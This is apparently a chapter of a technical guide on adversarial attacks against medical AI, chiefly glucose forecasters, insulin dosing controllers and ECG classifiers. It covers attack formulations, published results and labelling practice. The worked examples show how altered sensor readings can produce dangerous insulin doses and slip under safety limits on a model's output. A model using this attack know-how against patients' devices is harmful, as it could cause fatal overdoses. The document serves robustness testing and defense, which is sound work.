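$$\max_{\delta}\ f(g+\delta,\,u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon,\quad a \le g_i+\delta_i \le b,\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_0 \le k$$

The first limit is the perturbation budget in mg/dL. The second keeps every altered reading between the bounds $a$ and $b$. The third allows at most $k$ readings to change, where $\lVert\delta\rVert_0$ is the number of changed readings. A tester can also limit the jump between neighbouring readings. The other data $u$ stay fixed unless the attacker can alter them too.

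The attack succeeds if it pushes the forecast over a clinical threshold $\tau$ that the actual glucose does not cross:

$$f(g,u) \le \tau, \qquad y \le \tau, \qquad f(g+\delta,\,u) > \tau$$

where $y$ is the actual glucose at the time of the forecast. The first condition leaves out cases that the model gets wrong without any attack. With $\tau = 180$, the formula describes a false high. To describe an attack that hides an approaching low, set $\tau = 70$ and require $y$ and the clean forecast to be below it. For a false low, the attacker minimises the forecast and the inequalities reverse.

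Maximising the forecast is usually better than maximising its error. A tester who simulates a live attack doesn't know the actual future glucose, so they can only measure error against the clean forecast. The squared difference from the clean forecast has zero gradient at the unperturbed input, so PGD has no direction to follow unless it starts from a random perturbation. Maximising error could also push the forecast down, which is the wrong direction for testing excess insulin.

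If the bounds don't interfere, the best attack on a linear forecaster, $f = w_0 + \sum_i w_i g_i$, changes the $k$ readings with the largest absolute weights by $\varepsilon$ each. This moves the forecast by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of those absolute weights. Because glucose changes slowly, the latest readings are the most informative and tend to have the largest weights.

*GlucOS* (2024), a paper on a secure insulin delivery system, describes an attacker who influences a person's glucose readings through the carbohydrates in their food, without touching the sensor. Because the readings are true, the resulting trace is always physiologically possible, but the correct forecast changes along with it. The trace is therefore an adversarial example only if the model's forecast of the person's real glucose is wrong.

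### From one false reading to a dose

A toy forecaster shows how much a single reading can matter. Suppose it takes the change over the last five minutes and assumes that glucose will keep changing at that rate for 30 minutes, or six more readings:

$$f = g_n + 6\,(g_n - g_{n-1}) = 7g_n - 6g_{n-1}$$

Steady readings of 100 mg/dL give a forecast of 100. If an attacker raises only the last one by 20, the forecast becomes $120 + 6 \times 20 = 240$. The correction part of the dose formula from the first section, with the forecast in place of the reading, a target of 110 and a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, then gives

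$$\frac{240 - 110}{50} = 2.6 \text{ units}$$

The person needs no correction, since 100 mg/dL is already below the target. At 50 mg/dL per unit, 2.6 units would lower glucose by 130 mg/dL. Glucose cannot fall that far from 100, but the dose would be dangerous without food.

Raising every reading by 20 does much less harm, because the slope stays flat and the forecast rises only to 120. A test with only constant offsets would therefore miss this forecaster's main weakness.

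The 2.6 units depend heavily on the forecasting rule. The same false reading has these effects on three simple rules:

| Rule | 30-minute forecast (mg/dL) | Suggested correction (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last reading | 120 | 0.2 |
| Extend the slope over the last 15 minutes | 160 | 1.0 |
| Extend the slope over the last 5 minutes | 240 | 2.6 |

The first rule is a standard baseline called zero-order hold, which *From Prediction to Practice* (2026) compares with recurrent networks, transformers and other forecasters. On ordinary inputs, a trained network will probably react less than the third rule. Its training data contain sensor noise and many short rises that soon level off, so extending every slope in full would give it a large average error. But an attack searches for unusual inputs on which the network overreacts.

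The device then limits how much the forecast can affect the dose. Dose calculators commonly subtract insulin still active from an earlier dose, and pumps have a maximum dose. A system that adjusts insulin every five minutes may also deliver a correction in small steps. If it could add at most 0.3 units per step, for example, one false reading would add no more than that before the next reading arrived. If the next reading is a true 100, the toy rule calculates a fall of 20 and forecasts $100 - 6 \times 20 = -20$, an impossible value that would make any controller stop insulin. A person who accepts the full 2.6 units from a dose calculator has no such protection. *GlucOS* notes that insulin cannot be removed from the body after delivery, so a limit has to be applied before the pump delivers the dose.

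### A search that needs no gradient

The Universal Robustness Evaluation Toolkit (URET), which Eykholt and colleagues built at IBM Research, searches for adversarial examples by trying allowed changes. The user lists the changes, such as raising or lowering a reading, and the rules that every altered input must satisfy. A rule can link several inputs, so if one input is the sum of two others, URET can recalculate it whenever either of them changes.

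URET treats possible inputs as points on a map and allowed changes as steps between them. In the setting relevant here, it tries every allowed step from the current point, runs the model on each result and scores the output. It then repeats this from each of the few best inputs, a method called beam search, until an input meets the attacker's goal or it reaches the step limit. Faster settings estimate which steps are promising without trying them all, but they tend to succeed less often.

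In a two-round example with the toy forecaster, the last two readings are both 100, each step raises or lowers one of them by 10, and the goal is a forecast above 180. The four possible first steps give forecasts of 170, 160, 40 and 30. URET keeps the two steps with the highest forecasts, which are raising the last reading (170) and lowering the one before it (160). In the second round, raising the last reading again gives a forecast of 240, so the search succeeds after at most 12 forecasts.

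If a rule also limits the difference between neighbouring readings to 15, any second step that would raise the forecast creates a gap of 20, so the search ends at 170 and fails. A forecaster can therefore look robust because of a rule the tester chose, and a report of the result should include that rule.

Beam search can also miss a successful combination that begins with an unpromising step, so a failed search, like a failed PGD attack, does not prove that the model is robust.

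### The attack on forecasters trained on OhioT1DM

Elnawawy and colleagues used URET in their 2024 attack on glucose forecasts. Because the models in commercial apps are secret, they attacked a published forecaster by Rubin-Falcone and colleagues. It is a bidirectional long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes a series forwards and backwards and carries information from one reading to the next. Elnawawy's team tested seven versions, one for each of the six OhioT1DM patients from 2020 and one trained on all the patients. Each patient had about 10,000 readings for training and 2,500 for testing.

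The attack could change only CGM readings, but it used the other data to find which changes worked best. Altered readings had to lie between 125 and 499 mg/dL in the fasting test and between 180 and 499 mg/dL in the after-meal test. Elnawawy and colleagues classify glucose above the lower bound as hyperglycemic in each state, and 499 is the highest value in the dataset. Another rule linked each reading to the dataset's marker for missing values, so that the model would not treat a gap as a reading of zero.

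Before the attack, the root mean square error averaged about 18.3 mg/dL across the seven models and was about 21 mg/dL for the worst. The attack increased the error, always by more in the after-meal test than in the fasting test. This is unsurprising, since the after-meal test has a higher lower bound, which forces the readings further from the true values. The paper charts the errors after the attack but doesn't state their values.

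The paper reports how often the attack produced a false forecast of hyperglycemia. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages for individual patients, whose vulnerability varied widely.

| Original glucose | Fasting test (altered readings above 125) | After-meal test (altered readings above 180) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.4 to 100 | 44.2 to 97.9 |
| Low | 72.4 to 100 | 28.0 to 100 |

These rates reflect large changes to the readings, so they do not show that small changes fool the models. To reach the allowed range, a reading of 90 mg/dL has to rise by at least 35 mg/dL in the fasting test and 90 mg/dL in the after-meal test. A reading of 60 mg/dL has to rise by at least 120 mg/dL in the after-meal test. A forecaster that repeated the last reading would fail every time the attack altered that reading, because the false value is already in the hyperglycemic range. Compared with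 that forecaster, the models for patients with low attack success rates were fairly good at discounting false readings.

The fasting test has a different problem because its threshold, 125 mg/dL, is close to normal. A model with a typical error of 18 mg/dL will sometimes forecast more than 125 for a person whose glucose is 115. A tester therefore needs the same percentages for unaltered readings to isolate the effect of the attack. A false forecast just above 125 may also do little harm. With the target and correction factor from the toy case, a forecast of 126 gives a suggested insulin dose of about 0.3 units, compared with 1.4 units for a forecast of 181.

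Elnawawy and colleagues say that errors of this size would cause a potentially fatal insulin overdose, but their experiment only forecast glucose and did not calculate doses. The OhioT1DM data could not have shown the effect of an overdose either, because recorded glucose does not respond to new insulin. The experiment is good evidence that false CGM readings can distort a neural forecaster's predictions, but much weaker evidence about what would happen to a patient.

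### Scoring harm and tightening the budget

A success rate counts a forecast of 181 the same as one of 400. Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Good Ones*, ran the attack on the other six OhioT1DM patients as well and gave each altered forecast a risk score:

$$R = S \times \big(f(g,u) - f(g+\delta,\,u)\big)^2$$

The weight $S$ is 64 if the model forecasts high glucose when the correct forecast is low, 32 if it forecasts high when normal is correct, and 16 if it forecasts normal when low is correct. Errors in the other direction have weights of 8 or less because they lead to too little insulin, which usually does harm more slowly than too much.

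The squared difference can affect the score more than these weights do. Moving a forecast from 90 to 210 scores $32 \times 120^2 = 460{,}800$, while moving one from 65 to 75 scores only $16 \times 10^2 = 1{,}600$, even though the smaller change could silence the alarm for a real low. A tester who cares about hidden lows should report them separately. The researchers had no clinical specialists to set the weights and acknowledge that the choice may affect their results.

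In *ROAST*, the same group (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) later added attacks with much smaller changes. They ran FGSM and PGD on the glucose model, changing each reading by at most 20 mg/dL, with PGD taking ten steps of 4 mg/dL. The 20 mg/dL limit is not far above ordinary sensor error, so these attacks better test whether a model overreacts to small changes. For URET, they kept five candidates in each round and allowed two steps. If each step altered one reading, URET changed at most two readings per forecast.

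According to the paper, altered glucose values also had to stay above 125 or 180 mg/dL. A reading below 105 cannot reach 125 with a budget of 20, so the minimum and the budget conflict for most normal readings. Anyone comparing the results with another model's would need to find out which of the two applied to FGSM and PGD.

### Models that choose the dose

Some neural networks output an insulin dose directly, without a separate forecast. *ReLUSyn* (Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues, 2021) tests a controller that takes the latest 37 glucose and 37 insulin values. Two more networks learn the lowest and highest safe doses, and any dose outside that range is flagged. ReLUSyn searches for the smallest input changes that raise the dose while keeping it just below the upper limit, so that it is not flagged.

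In the strictest tests, which used one set of starting inputs, changing a single input never worked, but changing two worked for 13 of the 2,701 possible pairs. In looser tests on 201 sets of inputs, 293 of 14,874 single changes succeeded, as did 2,369 of 542,901 paired changes. The rate was lower for pairs partly because the size of each change was more tightly limited. When ReLUSyn could change all 74 inputs, it succeeded in every case. Success therefore depended heavily on how many inputs the attacker could change. A safety limit on the output did not detect an attack designed to stay within it.

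These results are hard to interpret clinically. The paper gives typical insulin doses of 100 to 300 and glucose readings of 0 to 0.3 mg/dL. Both ranges would make sense if the labels were swapped, with glucose at 100 to 300 mg/dL and insulin at up to 0.3 units. If so, the attack may have shifted a predicted glucose level instead of a dose.

Other controllers learn to dose by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and learns from the rewards that follow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020) tests one on 30 simulated patients, ten each of children, adolescents and adults. An attack on such a controller needs a different objective, because every dose changes the glucose that the sensor measures later. In simplified form, it is

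$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} h(G_t) \quad \text{where} \quad G_{t+1} = P\big(G_t,\ \pi(G_t+\delta_t)\big)$$

Here $G_t$ is the actual glucose at step $t$, $\pi$ is the controller, $P$ is the simulated patient and $h$ measures harm, for example by counting the steps below 70 mg/dL. A small excess at each step can accumulate, which may be why changes of about 1 mg/dL were enough in the 2024 experiment by Chang and colleagues that Niu and Lam describe. The controller can also recover, because its later readings reflect the fall in glucose unless the attacker hides it. Neither effect can appear in a test on recorded data.

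Little work has been published on these attacks. *On the Security of RL-Based Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2026), an update of an October 2024 workshop paper, tests a prominent controller called RL4BG against two kinds of glucose sensor malfunction. Natural errors or an attacker can cause these malfunctions. Testing both causes together is sensible because the controller receives only the reading and has no direct information about why a reading is wrong.

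### Foundation models for time series and glucose

A time-series foundation model learns from many kinds of data, such as electricity use, traffic and weather, and can then forecast a new series without further training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six of them: TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS. Their perturbations had to satisfy two limits at once:

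$$\lVert\delta\rVert_0 \le rL, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where $L$ is the number of readings the model receives, $r$ is the share that may change, and $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any reading. By default, the attack altered the last readings before the forecast, because the gradients were usually largest there. The toy forecaster above is an extreme case of the same pattern.

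Averaged over several budgets, PGD added about 15 to 49 times the clean error to TimesFM's forecasts, depending on the dataset, but only 0.04 to 1.63 times the clean error to those of TimeMoE, UniTS and Moirai. Zhang and colleagues caution that such ratios can exaggerate the damage when the clean error is very small. A test on glucose should therefore also report the error in mg/dL.

TimeMoE's resistance to PGD partly overstates its robustness. Zhang and colleagues also used SimBA, a black-box attack that tries one change at a time and keeps those that make the forecast worse. SimBA damaged TimeMoE's forecasts more than PGD did on all eight datasets, even though it uses less information about the model. TimeMoE sends each input through only some of its components, which probably disrupts the gradient that PGD needs.

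Attackers can also push a forecast towards a shape they choose. Zhang and colleagues created target forecasts by scaling the clean forecast, flipping it, adding a steady drift or shifting part of it, and then searched for inputs that produced each target. Changes to the whole forecast were easier to achieve than changes to one part. This suggests that a general upward drift in a glucose forecast may be easier to induce than a brief false peak, although none of the study's eight datasets contains glucose readings.

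The budgets do not translate directly to a CGM. The models received 128 readings, which at five-minute intervals would be 10 hours and 40 minutes of glucose data. The smallest share altered in the main results, a quarter, would be 32 readings, or 2 hours and 40 minutes of data. The size limit is also hard to apply, because Zhang and colleagues multiply $\varepsilon$ by the variance of the series, which for glucose is in squared units. If a tester first rescaled the readings to a standard deviation of one, the main budgets of 0.25 to 1 would correspond to 12.5 to 50 mg/dL for a trace with a standard deviation of 50 mg/dL. The lower end is close to sensor error, but the upper end is several times larger than sensor error.

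Longer histories made forecasts from unaltered readings more accurate but attacks more damaging. When PGD could change half the readings, extending the history from 128 to 512 readings increased the forecast error more than sevenfold. However, this also let the attacker alter 256 readings instead of 64, so the test does not show that a longer history is harmful when the number of false readings stays the same. For example, a Bluetooth attacker with a two-hour window could alter the same number of readings however long the history was.

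Several foundation models now specialise in glucose. *GlucoFM* (Li, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model trained on 109,066 hours of CGM data from 477 people. The model separates each day's readings into a slow trend and short-term deviations, and other models can use its output to classify diabetes risk or predict glucose after a meal. During training, the researchers added simulated sensor drift, short false drops and missing readings. This may help the model handle natural faults, but they chose the changes to resemble real sensor faults and did not search for the ones that would mislead the model most.

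Nobody appears to have published an adversarial attack on a CGM foundation model as of December 2026. GlucoFM's design suggests testing a constant offset and a single false reading separately, since the offset would mainly affect the slow trend and the false reading would mainly affect the short-term deviations. At least one such model, CGMformer, has public weights, so a tester could already run PGD on it with full knowledge of the network.

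## Checking and labelling the examples

An attack produces an altered signal and a new answer from the model, but this does not show that the correct answer has stayed the same. Han and colleagues' definition of an adversarial example also requires the altered signal to look like a real input. A tester has to check both conditions and record the results in enough detail for others to see what caused each error.

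### Four labels and two complete records

Each record needs four separate labels: the clinical truth, the model's answer to the original signal, its answer to the altered signal, and the cause of any abnormality, which can be an attack, a sensor fault or a medical event. If a record were marked only "adversarial", a reader couldn't tell whether the attack caused an error. When the model labels an altered ECG atrial fibrillation, for example, it may have given the same answer before the attack, or the patient may really have atrial fibrillation.

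Calculating success from these labels is better than storing it, because definitions of success differ. The table shows one complete record of each kind. The values are invented, but the attack settings resemble those in published work.

| Field | ECG record | Glucose record |
|---|---|---|
| Source window | CinC 2017, one recording, samples 1 to 9,000 (30 seconds) | AZT1D, one person, 24 five-minute readings ending at 14:00 on day 9 |
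| Patient and split | No patient number available; test set | Patient 12; test set |
| Clinical truth | Normal rhythm | 152 mg/dL |
| Source of the truth | Revised competition label, confirmed by three cardiologists | Sensor reading at 14:30 in the original recording |
| Model's answer before | Normal (97 percent) | 158 mg/dL |
| Model's answer after | Atrial fibrillation (99 percent) | 196 mg/dL |
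| Cause | Attack | Attack |
| Attack method | SAP, 40 steps of 0.001 mV, random start, white-box | PGD, 10 steps of 4 mg/dL, random start, white-box |
| Budget | 0.01 mV per sample | 20 mg/dL per reading; altered values stay between 40 and 400 mg/dL |
| Target model | 13-layer convolutional network, version 1.2 | Bidirectional LSTM, 30-minute forecast, version 3.0 |
| Seed | 17 | 23 |
| Stored signals | Original and perturbation, in mV | Original and perturbation, in mg/dL, by timestamp |
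| Checks | Same diagnosis from 3 of 3 cardiologists; 1 of 3 suspected tampering | Repeating the last altered reading forecasts 170 mg/dL, below the 180 threshold |

The seed is the number that fixes the program's random choices. PGD with a random start can produce different examples on each run, so recreating a particular one requires the seed.

The perturbation budget needs a unit. *ROAST* (Elnawawy and colleagues) gives it as 20 mg/dL for glucose, but as 0.2 "in the MIMIC model's input representation" for a model that predicts deaths in hospital. A reader cannot convert 0.2 into heartbeats per minute without knowing how that model scales its inputs.

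Glucose perturbations also need timestamps, because each reading appears in many overlapping windows. Su, Bao and Zhang point out in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) that attacks usually treat each window separately and can therefore assign contradictory values to the same reading. For example, to push up the forecast of the previous section's toy forecaster, $f = 7g_n - 6g_{n-1}$, with a budget of 20 mg/dL, an attacker raises the latest reading by 20 and lowers the one before it by 20. Five minutes later, the raised reading has become the one before the latest, so the attack on the new window lowers it by 20, even though a sensor can send only one value for each time.

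If the true readings are all 100, this window-by-window test gives a forecast of 360 at every step, but no sequence of false readings could sustain that. For each reading, Su and colleagues instead add up the gradients from all the windows that contain it, then choose one change. In the toy case the sum is 7 − 6 = 1, so the attack raises every reading by 20, and the forecast settles at 120.

### Did the ECG diagnosis survive?

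Two doctors, a medicine specialist and a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, compared Han and colleagues' 250 pairs of original and perturbed tracings. On average, they judged 246.5 pairs (98.6 percent) to belong to the same class. This is good evidence that the smoothed perturbations rarely changed the diagnosis, but the test was easy to pass because anyone who sees two almost identical tracings together is likely to match them. The comparison also would not detect an original that was mislabelled in the dataset.

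Having only two doctors is a bigger problem than the number of pairs. If one doctor judged 4 of 250 pairs to differ, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval would be only about 4 percent. But two doctors are too few to show much about how much doctors in general would disagree, and the average does not show whether these two agreed with each other.

The same doctors also tried to pick out the altered tracing in each pair. They succeeded in 95 percent of 100 pairs made with plain PGD and 62 percent of 100 pairs made with the smooth method. Guessing would give 50 percent, so 62 percent does not mean that they noticed the change in 62 percent of pairs. If a doctor notices the change in a share $q$ of pairs and guesses in the rest, the share of correct answers is

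$$c = q + \frac{1-q}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = 2c - 1$$

This gives 24 percent for the smooth method and 90 percent for PGD. For the smooth method, the electrophysiology specialist scored 65 percent and the other doctor 59 percent. Someone guessing on 100 pairs would get at least 65 right about once in 570 attempts, and at least 59 right about once in 23. The specialist therefore probably noticed a difference, while the other doctor may have been guessing. Han and colleagues call the altered tracings indistinguishable from the originals, which is slightly too strong. In ordinary practice, though, a doctor has no original to compare them with, so the changes would be harder to spot.

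Chen and colleagues ran a smaller test with a better design. They made three altered versions of each of 12 original ECGs, shuffled all 48 tracings and asked three cardiologists to classify each one. Each cardiologist gave every altered tracing the same class as its original. One of them disagreed with the dataset's label for one original, calling atrial fibrillation "other rhythm", an error that a comparison of pairs would have missed. However, the 108 judgments of altered tracings concern only 12 recordings. With no failures in 12 recordings, the failure rate could still be as high as 22 percent, by the formula used earlier for small groups of patients.

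One of the three versions came from the sum-of-squares attack, which leaves rows of small peaks that Chen and colleagues describe as almost impossible in a heart rhythm. The cardiologists still gave these tracings their original class. Because a tracing can look wrong and keep its diagnosis, the ECG record above has separate results for diagnosis and suspected tampering. People without medical training can judge a tracing's appearance but not its diagnosis. Chen and colleagues paid 57 online workers to choose which of two altered tracings looked closer to the original, and in 81 percent of trials the workers chose the one made with the smoothness measure over the one made with the sum of squares.

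The cardiologists' method also limits how far the result extends. According to Chen and colleagues, the cardiologists probably classified the rhythm from the intervals between peaks, while most of the perturbation fell in the troughs. A diagnosis that depends on the shape of the ST segment could change even if those intervals stay the same. A tester who switches from rhythm labels to heart attack labels therefore needs a new panel of cardiologists.

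Some altered recordings will fail the check. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) used an image generator to alter X-rays, and clinical review found a changed diagnosis in 4.1 percent of cases. The tester should remove such cases from the count of successful attacks, since the model may have been right about them.

Automatic similarity scores are cheaper than having doctors check the examples, but they can miss medically important changes. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* includes a term in its attack, such as cosine similarity, meant to keep the perturbation from changing the ECG's meaning. Deleting the P wave from the first section's toy heartbeat changes its three samples from (0.10, 1.00, 0.20) mV to (0, 1.00, 0.20) mV. The cosine similarity between the two versions is 0.995 out of a possible 1, because the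 tall QRS peak dominates the calculation, yet a missing P wave is one of the signs of atrial fibrillation. A similarity score can screen out gross distortions before doctors check the examples, but it cannot replace their check.

### When the perturbation draws a heart attack

SCAR, the universal attack by Jia and Liao, may add the ST elevation typical of a heart attack to an ECG tracing. If the patient has not had a heart attack, a model that reports one is wrong about the patient, but it may still have read the altered tracing correctly, because a cardiologist who saw only that tracing might give the same answer.

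An ECG classifier receives only the tracing, so it is fair to judge its output against what competent readers would conclude from the altered tracing alone. By this standard, a tracing altered to show a convincing heart attack is a forged record, much like another patient's ECG filed under this patient's name. Jia and Liao call the technique "semantic morphological forgery".

The distinction affects the remedy, even if it makes no difference to a patient who gets unnecessary treatment. A more robust classifier does not protect against a convincing forgery, and developers who train a model on forgeries that still carry their original labels may teach it to ignore real ST elevation.

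At least some SCAR recordings appear to be forgeries. Jia and Liao report that cardiologists judged changes of up to 0.2 mV in the chest leads to be consistent with plausible disease, specifically ST elevation. But they do not give the number of cardiologists or tracings, and a cardiologist can find a tracing plausible without diagnosing a heart attack.

A better test would mix altered tracings with untouched ones, some from people who had heart attacks and some from people who did not, and ask several cardiologists to diagnose each one. If they give an altered tracing its original diagnosis, it is an adversarial example. If they instead diagnose a heart attack, it is a forgery. If they disagree, the tester should report the tracing separately and leave it out of robust accuracy. Each altered recording needs its own label, because the same added waveform may raise the ST segment in one patient's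 tracing and fall harmlessly elsewhere in another's.

### The correct answer for a glucose forecast

For a 30-minute glucose forecast, the correct answer is the reading 30 minutes later in the original recording. For a model that classifies current glucose, such as a low-glucose alarm, the correct answer is the unaltered current reading. Both readings contain sensor error, so a fingerstick result from the same moment is better if one exists. If the later reading is missing, the tester should drop the window instead of estimating it.

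The later glucose reading can serve as the correct answer because the false readings never reached the patient or the pump. With a simulated patient, the false readings do affect later glucose, so the tester has to run the simulation twice, with and without the attack, and keep both results.

Some studies treat the model's forecast on unaltered data as the truth. Zhang and colleagues do this when constructing their attacks, but warn that it biases robustness scores, so scores can't be compared directly between models with different errors on unaltered data. In *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy and colleagues also calculate their risk score from the gap between the model's forecasts on unaltered and altered data.

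This can make an improved forecast count as a successful attack. Suppose the clean forecast is 150 mg/dL, the altered forecast is 185, and glucose later measures 190. The attack has reduced the error from 40 to 5, but the risk score still treats the change as a false move from normal to high glucose and comes to $32 \times 35^2 = 39{,}200$.

The score can also hide harm. If the clean forecast is 95, the altered forecast is 120 and glucose later measures 65, the score records no dangerous change because both forecasts are in the normal range. But the model had already missed the low, and the attack increased its error from 30 to 55. A model that always forecast 120 would get a perfect robustness score.

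In *ROAST*, the same group replaced the gap between forecasts with the squared difference between the altered and original readings. This avoids treating a forecast as the truth, but it measures the attacker's change to the readings rather than the model's response. A reading 20 mg/dL too high gets the same score whether it moves the forecast by 2 or 140 mg/dL. Anyone can calculate all of these scores from a record that keeps the readings, both forecasts and the later measurement.

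The forgery problem also arises with glucose data. If an attacker replaces a reading of 90 with 250, almost any sensible forecaster will predict high glucose, so we learn little about the particular model from the error. A simple check is to use the last altered reading as the forecast and compare it with the model's. In the glucose record above, this gives 170, which is below the threshold of 180, while the network forecasts 196. This suggests that the network overreacted. If both forecasts had crossed the threshold, plain false data injection would have explained the error.

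### Attack, sensor fault or genuine event

The signal alone often cannot show what caused an abnormality. *KnowSafe* (2023) simulates insulin delivery and uses the same changes to glucose readings, freezing them or shifting them by a constant amount, to represent both accidental faults and attacks. The simulation covers about 25 years of patient time, but more data would not separate two causes that produce identical readings. The cause label has to come from the program that changes the readings, and that program should log the time, duration and size of every change.

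Labels for sensor faults are more convincing if they are based on faults that have occurred. *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2022) bases its simulated faults on FDA recalls. It lists, for example, the recall of a glucose meter that shut off at values above 1,023 instead of warning of extremely high glucose.

The cause of an example also needs a separate label from the harm. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) makes 882 fault injections for each simulated patient and labels the resulting hazards separately from the faults. An injected fault is still a fault if the pump's dose limit prevents any harm. The cause also needs a separate label from whether the sensor readings are correct, because in the food attack from *GlucOS* the readings are correct even though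 the cause is an attack.

Statistical outlier rules are a poor way to identify faults. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy and colleagues applied two common rules to unattacked data from OhioT1DM patients. One flagged an average of 11.9 percent of observations and the other 3.2 percent. They caution that a flagged value may be a real and medically important event. Labelling every outlier as a fault would therefore mislabel some of the readings for which patients most need an alarm.

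### A worked dataset: IoMT-SecAlarmBench

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins (2026) built a dataset around these cause labels in *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (IoMT is the "internet of medical things", meaning connected medical devices). They started with 750 intensive care recordings from the 2015 PhysioNet Challenge, each containing an alarm for a life-threatening heart rhythm that experts had judged true or false. They kept the 627 recordings that include both an ECG and a pulse signal from a light sensor, 231 with true alarms and 396 with false ones.

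They divided the recordings into ten-second windows and selected 1,173 clean ones from before the alarms, at most two per recording. They then altered each window in up to 38 ways for each of four attackers. One attacker controls only the pulse signal, one controls only the ECG, one alters both independently, and one alters both while keeping them consistent with each other. The alterations include replayed segments, brief spikes, frozen values, gradual drifts and constant offsets. The benchmark has roughly 200,000 windows, of which about 163,000 are attacked and about 39,000 are not.

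The benchmark's records are a good example of how to label attacks. For every attacked window, the benchmark keeps the clean original along with the affected signal, start time, duration and type of attack. Most of these alterations are not adversarial examples in the sense of FGSM or PGD, because nobody optimised them against a model.

Keeping the original signal lets researchers check whether an alarm would have sounded without the attack. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins run the same alarm algorithm on the original and attacked signals. It detects a stopped heart (no beat for at least four seconds), an extremely slow rate (below 40 beats a minute for five beats) or an extremely fast one (above 140 for 17 beats). The attack created any alarm that occurs only in the attacked signal and suppressed any that occurs only in the original. For example, replaying two seconds of the pulse signal suppressed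 38 percent of the alarms from a monitor that requires the ECG and pulse to agree.

That percentage rests on only 47 clean windows in which the monitor sounded an alarm. The algorithm can also be clinically wrong. A version that uses only the ECG detected 82 to 88 percent of the true alarms, depending on type, but sounded in 15 percent of normal windows from before the alarm. The comparison shows how an attack changes this algorithm's decision, which may differ from a doctor's.

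### The label audit

The first release of the benchmark labelled every window that ended before the alarm as normal. But the dangerous rhythm can begin up to ten seconds before the alarm, so some of these windows may contain the event. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins found 1,110 windows in this "alarm zone", compared with 622 in the event class. They now mark the alarm-zone windows separately and offer a version that labels them according to the experts' verdict.

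The correction barely affected general attack detection but made a large difference to the detection of genuine events. In one run, a classifier that sorted windows into attacks, faults and events had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) of zero for events. Relabelling the alarm zone raised the score to 0.20, which is still poor, so the labelling error explains only part of the classifier's difficulty with events.

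The audit also split the old "fault" class, because a false alarm from the bedside monitor doesn't prove that the sensor failed. The class had combined 4,368 windows with visible signal problems and 982 windows in which the monitor gave a false alarm but the signal looked mostly clean.

The attacked windows came from before the alarm and the events from after it, so a classifier might learn to tell them apart by their position in the recording instead of their cause. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins therefore also injected attacks into windows from after the alarm. Attack recognition stayed high, which suggests that it did not depend on position.

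### Keeping related windows together

The set of 163,000 attacked windows is less varied than its size suggests, because it consists of 139 versions of each of the same 1,173 originals. Some versions are nearly duplicates. Of the 16 combinations of shape and severity that push a signal outside its plausible range, only 10 are distinct, because the altered value is the same whatever the shape.

The test set for one attacker has 6,392 attacked windows, made up of 34 versions of each of 188 originals from 100 recordings. If the results for two versions of the same original have a correlation of 0.5, then by the earlier formula for repeated measurements, 34 versions carry as much information as 1.9 independent ones, and the whole set as much as about 365. To account for this, Ugwuabonyi and Perkins resample entire recordings when they calculate margins of error.

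The tester should split the data by patient before generating any attacks, then keep each original window and all its altered versions in the same part. If one version is in the training set and another is in the test set, a model can recognise the underlying heartbeat. A replay that uses another patient's signal contains data from two people, so both patients need to be in the same part.

The benchmark can guarantee only a split by recording, because the 2015 Challenge data have no patient ID numbers. One patient can contribute up to three alarms of each type, so the same person may be in both the training and test sets. That could make results look better than they would be for new patients, and nobody can measure by how much without the ID numbers.

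### When a model recognises the device

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins also examined WUSTL-EHMS-2020, a public dataset that combines network traffic with summaries of vital signs. With every column available, their classifier caught every attack and raised no false alarms. After they removed the device identifiers and certain network flags, it caught 49 percent of attacks. The hardware address of the sending device accounted for 59 percent of the total importance across the classifier's inputs. The classifier had largely learned to recognise the machine that sent the data, which would be useless against an attacker using a different machine.

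A running count of network packets also helped the classifier. All the data came from a single session, so the count showed when the attacks took place. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins's audit shows how this dataset can produce near-perfect scores. However, they did not repeat the exact settings of earlier studies, so the audit does not prove that every high score in the literature has the same explanation.

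ECG and glucose files can reveal which signals were altered in similar ways. For instance, if the attack code saves altered signals with more decimal places than the originals, a detector can learn to count decimal places. One way to check for such traces is to run some clean signals through the same code with a perturbation of zero. If a classifier can distinguish these copies from the untouched files, the processing has left a trace unrelated to the attack.

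## Releasing an adversarial dataset without exposing patients

A complete attack record contains the patient's original signal, so publishing the record also publishes that signal. Leaving out the originals helps very little, since the altered signals are almost identical to them.

### Why a perturbation does not hide the patient

With a budget of 0.01 mV, the attack by Han and colleagues leaves a 1 mV QRS complex within 1 percent of its true height. Glucose budgets are larger relative to the readings, but several altered versions of one trace can reveal the original. For example, if two published versions made with a budget of 15 mg/dL show the same reading as 127 and 97, the true value must be 112, the only number within 15 of both.

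Ki, Park and colleagues (2026), in *REAN*, compared ways of altering an ECG so that a model can no longer recognise the person. Their classifier picked the right person out of 186 for 96.4 percent of unaltered eight-second windows. Two earlier privacy methods changed the signals by only 0.3 and 3.2 percent, and the classifier was still right 96.6 and 88.2 percent of the time. Unlike these methods, attacks on the diagnosis aren't designed to hide the patient's identity.

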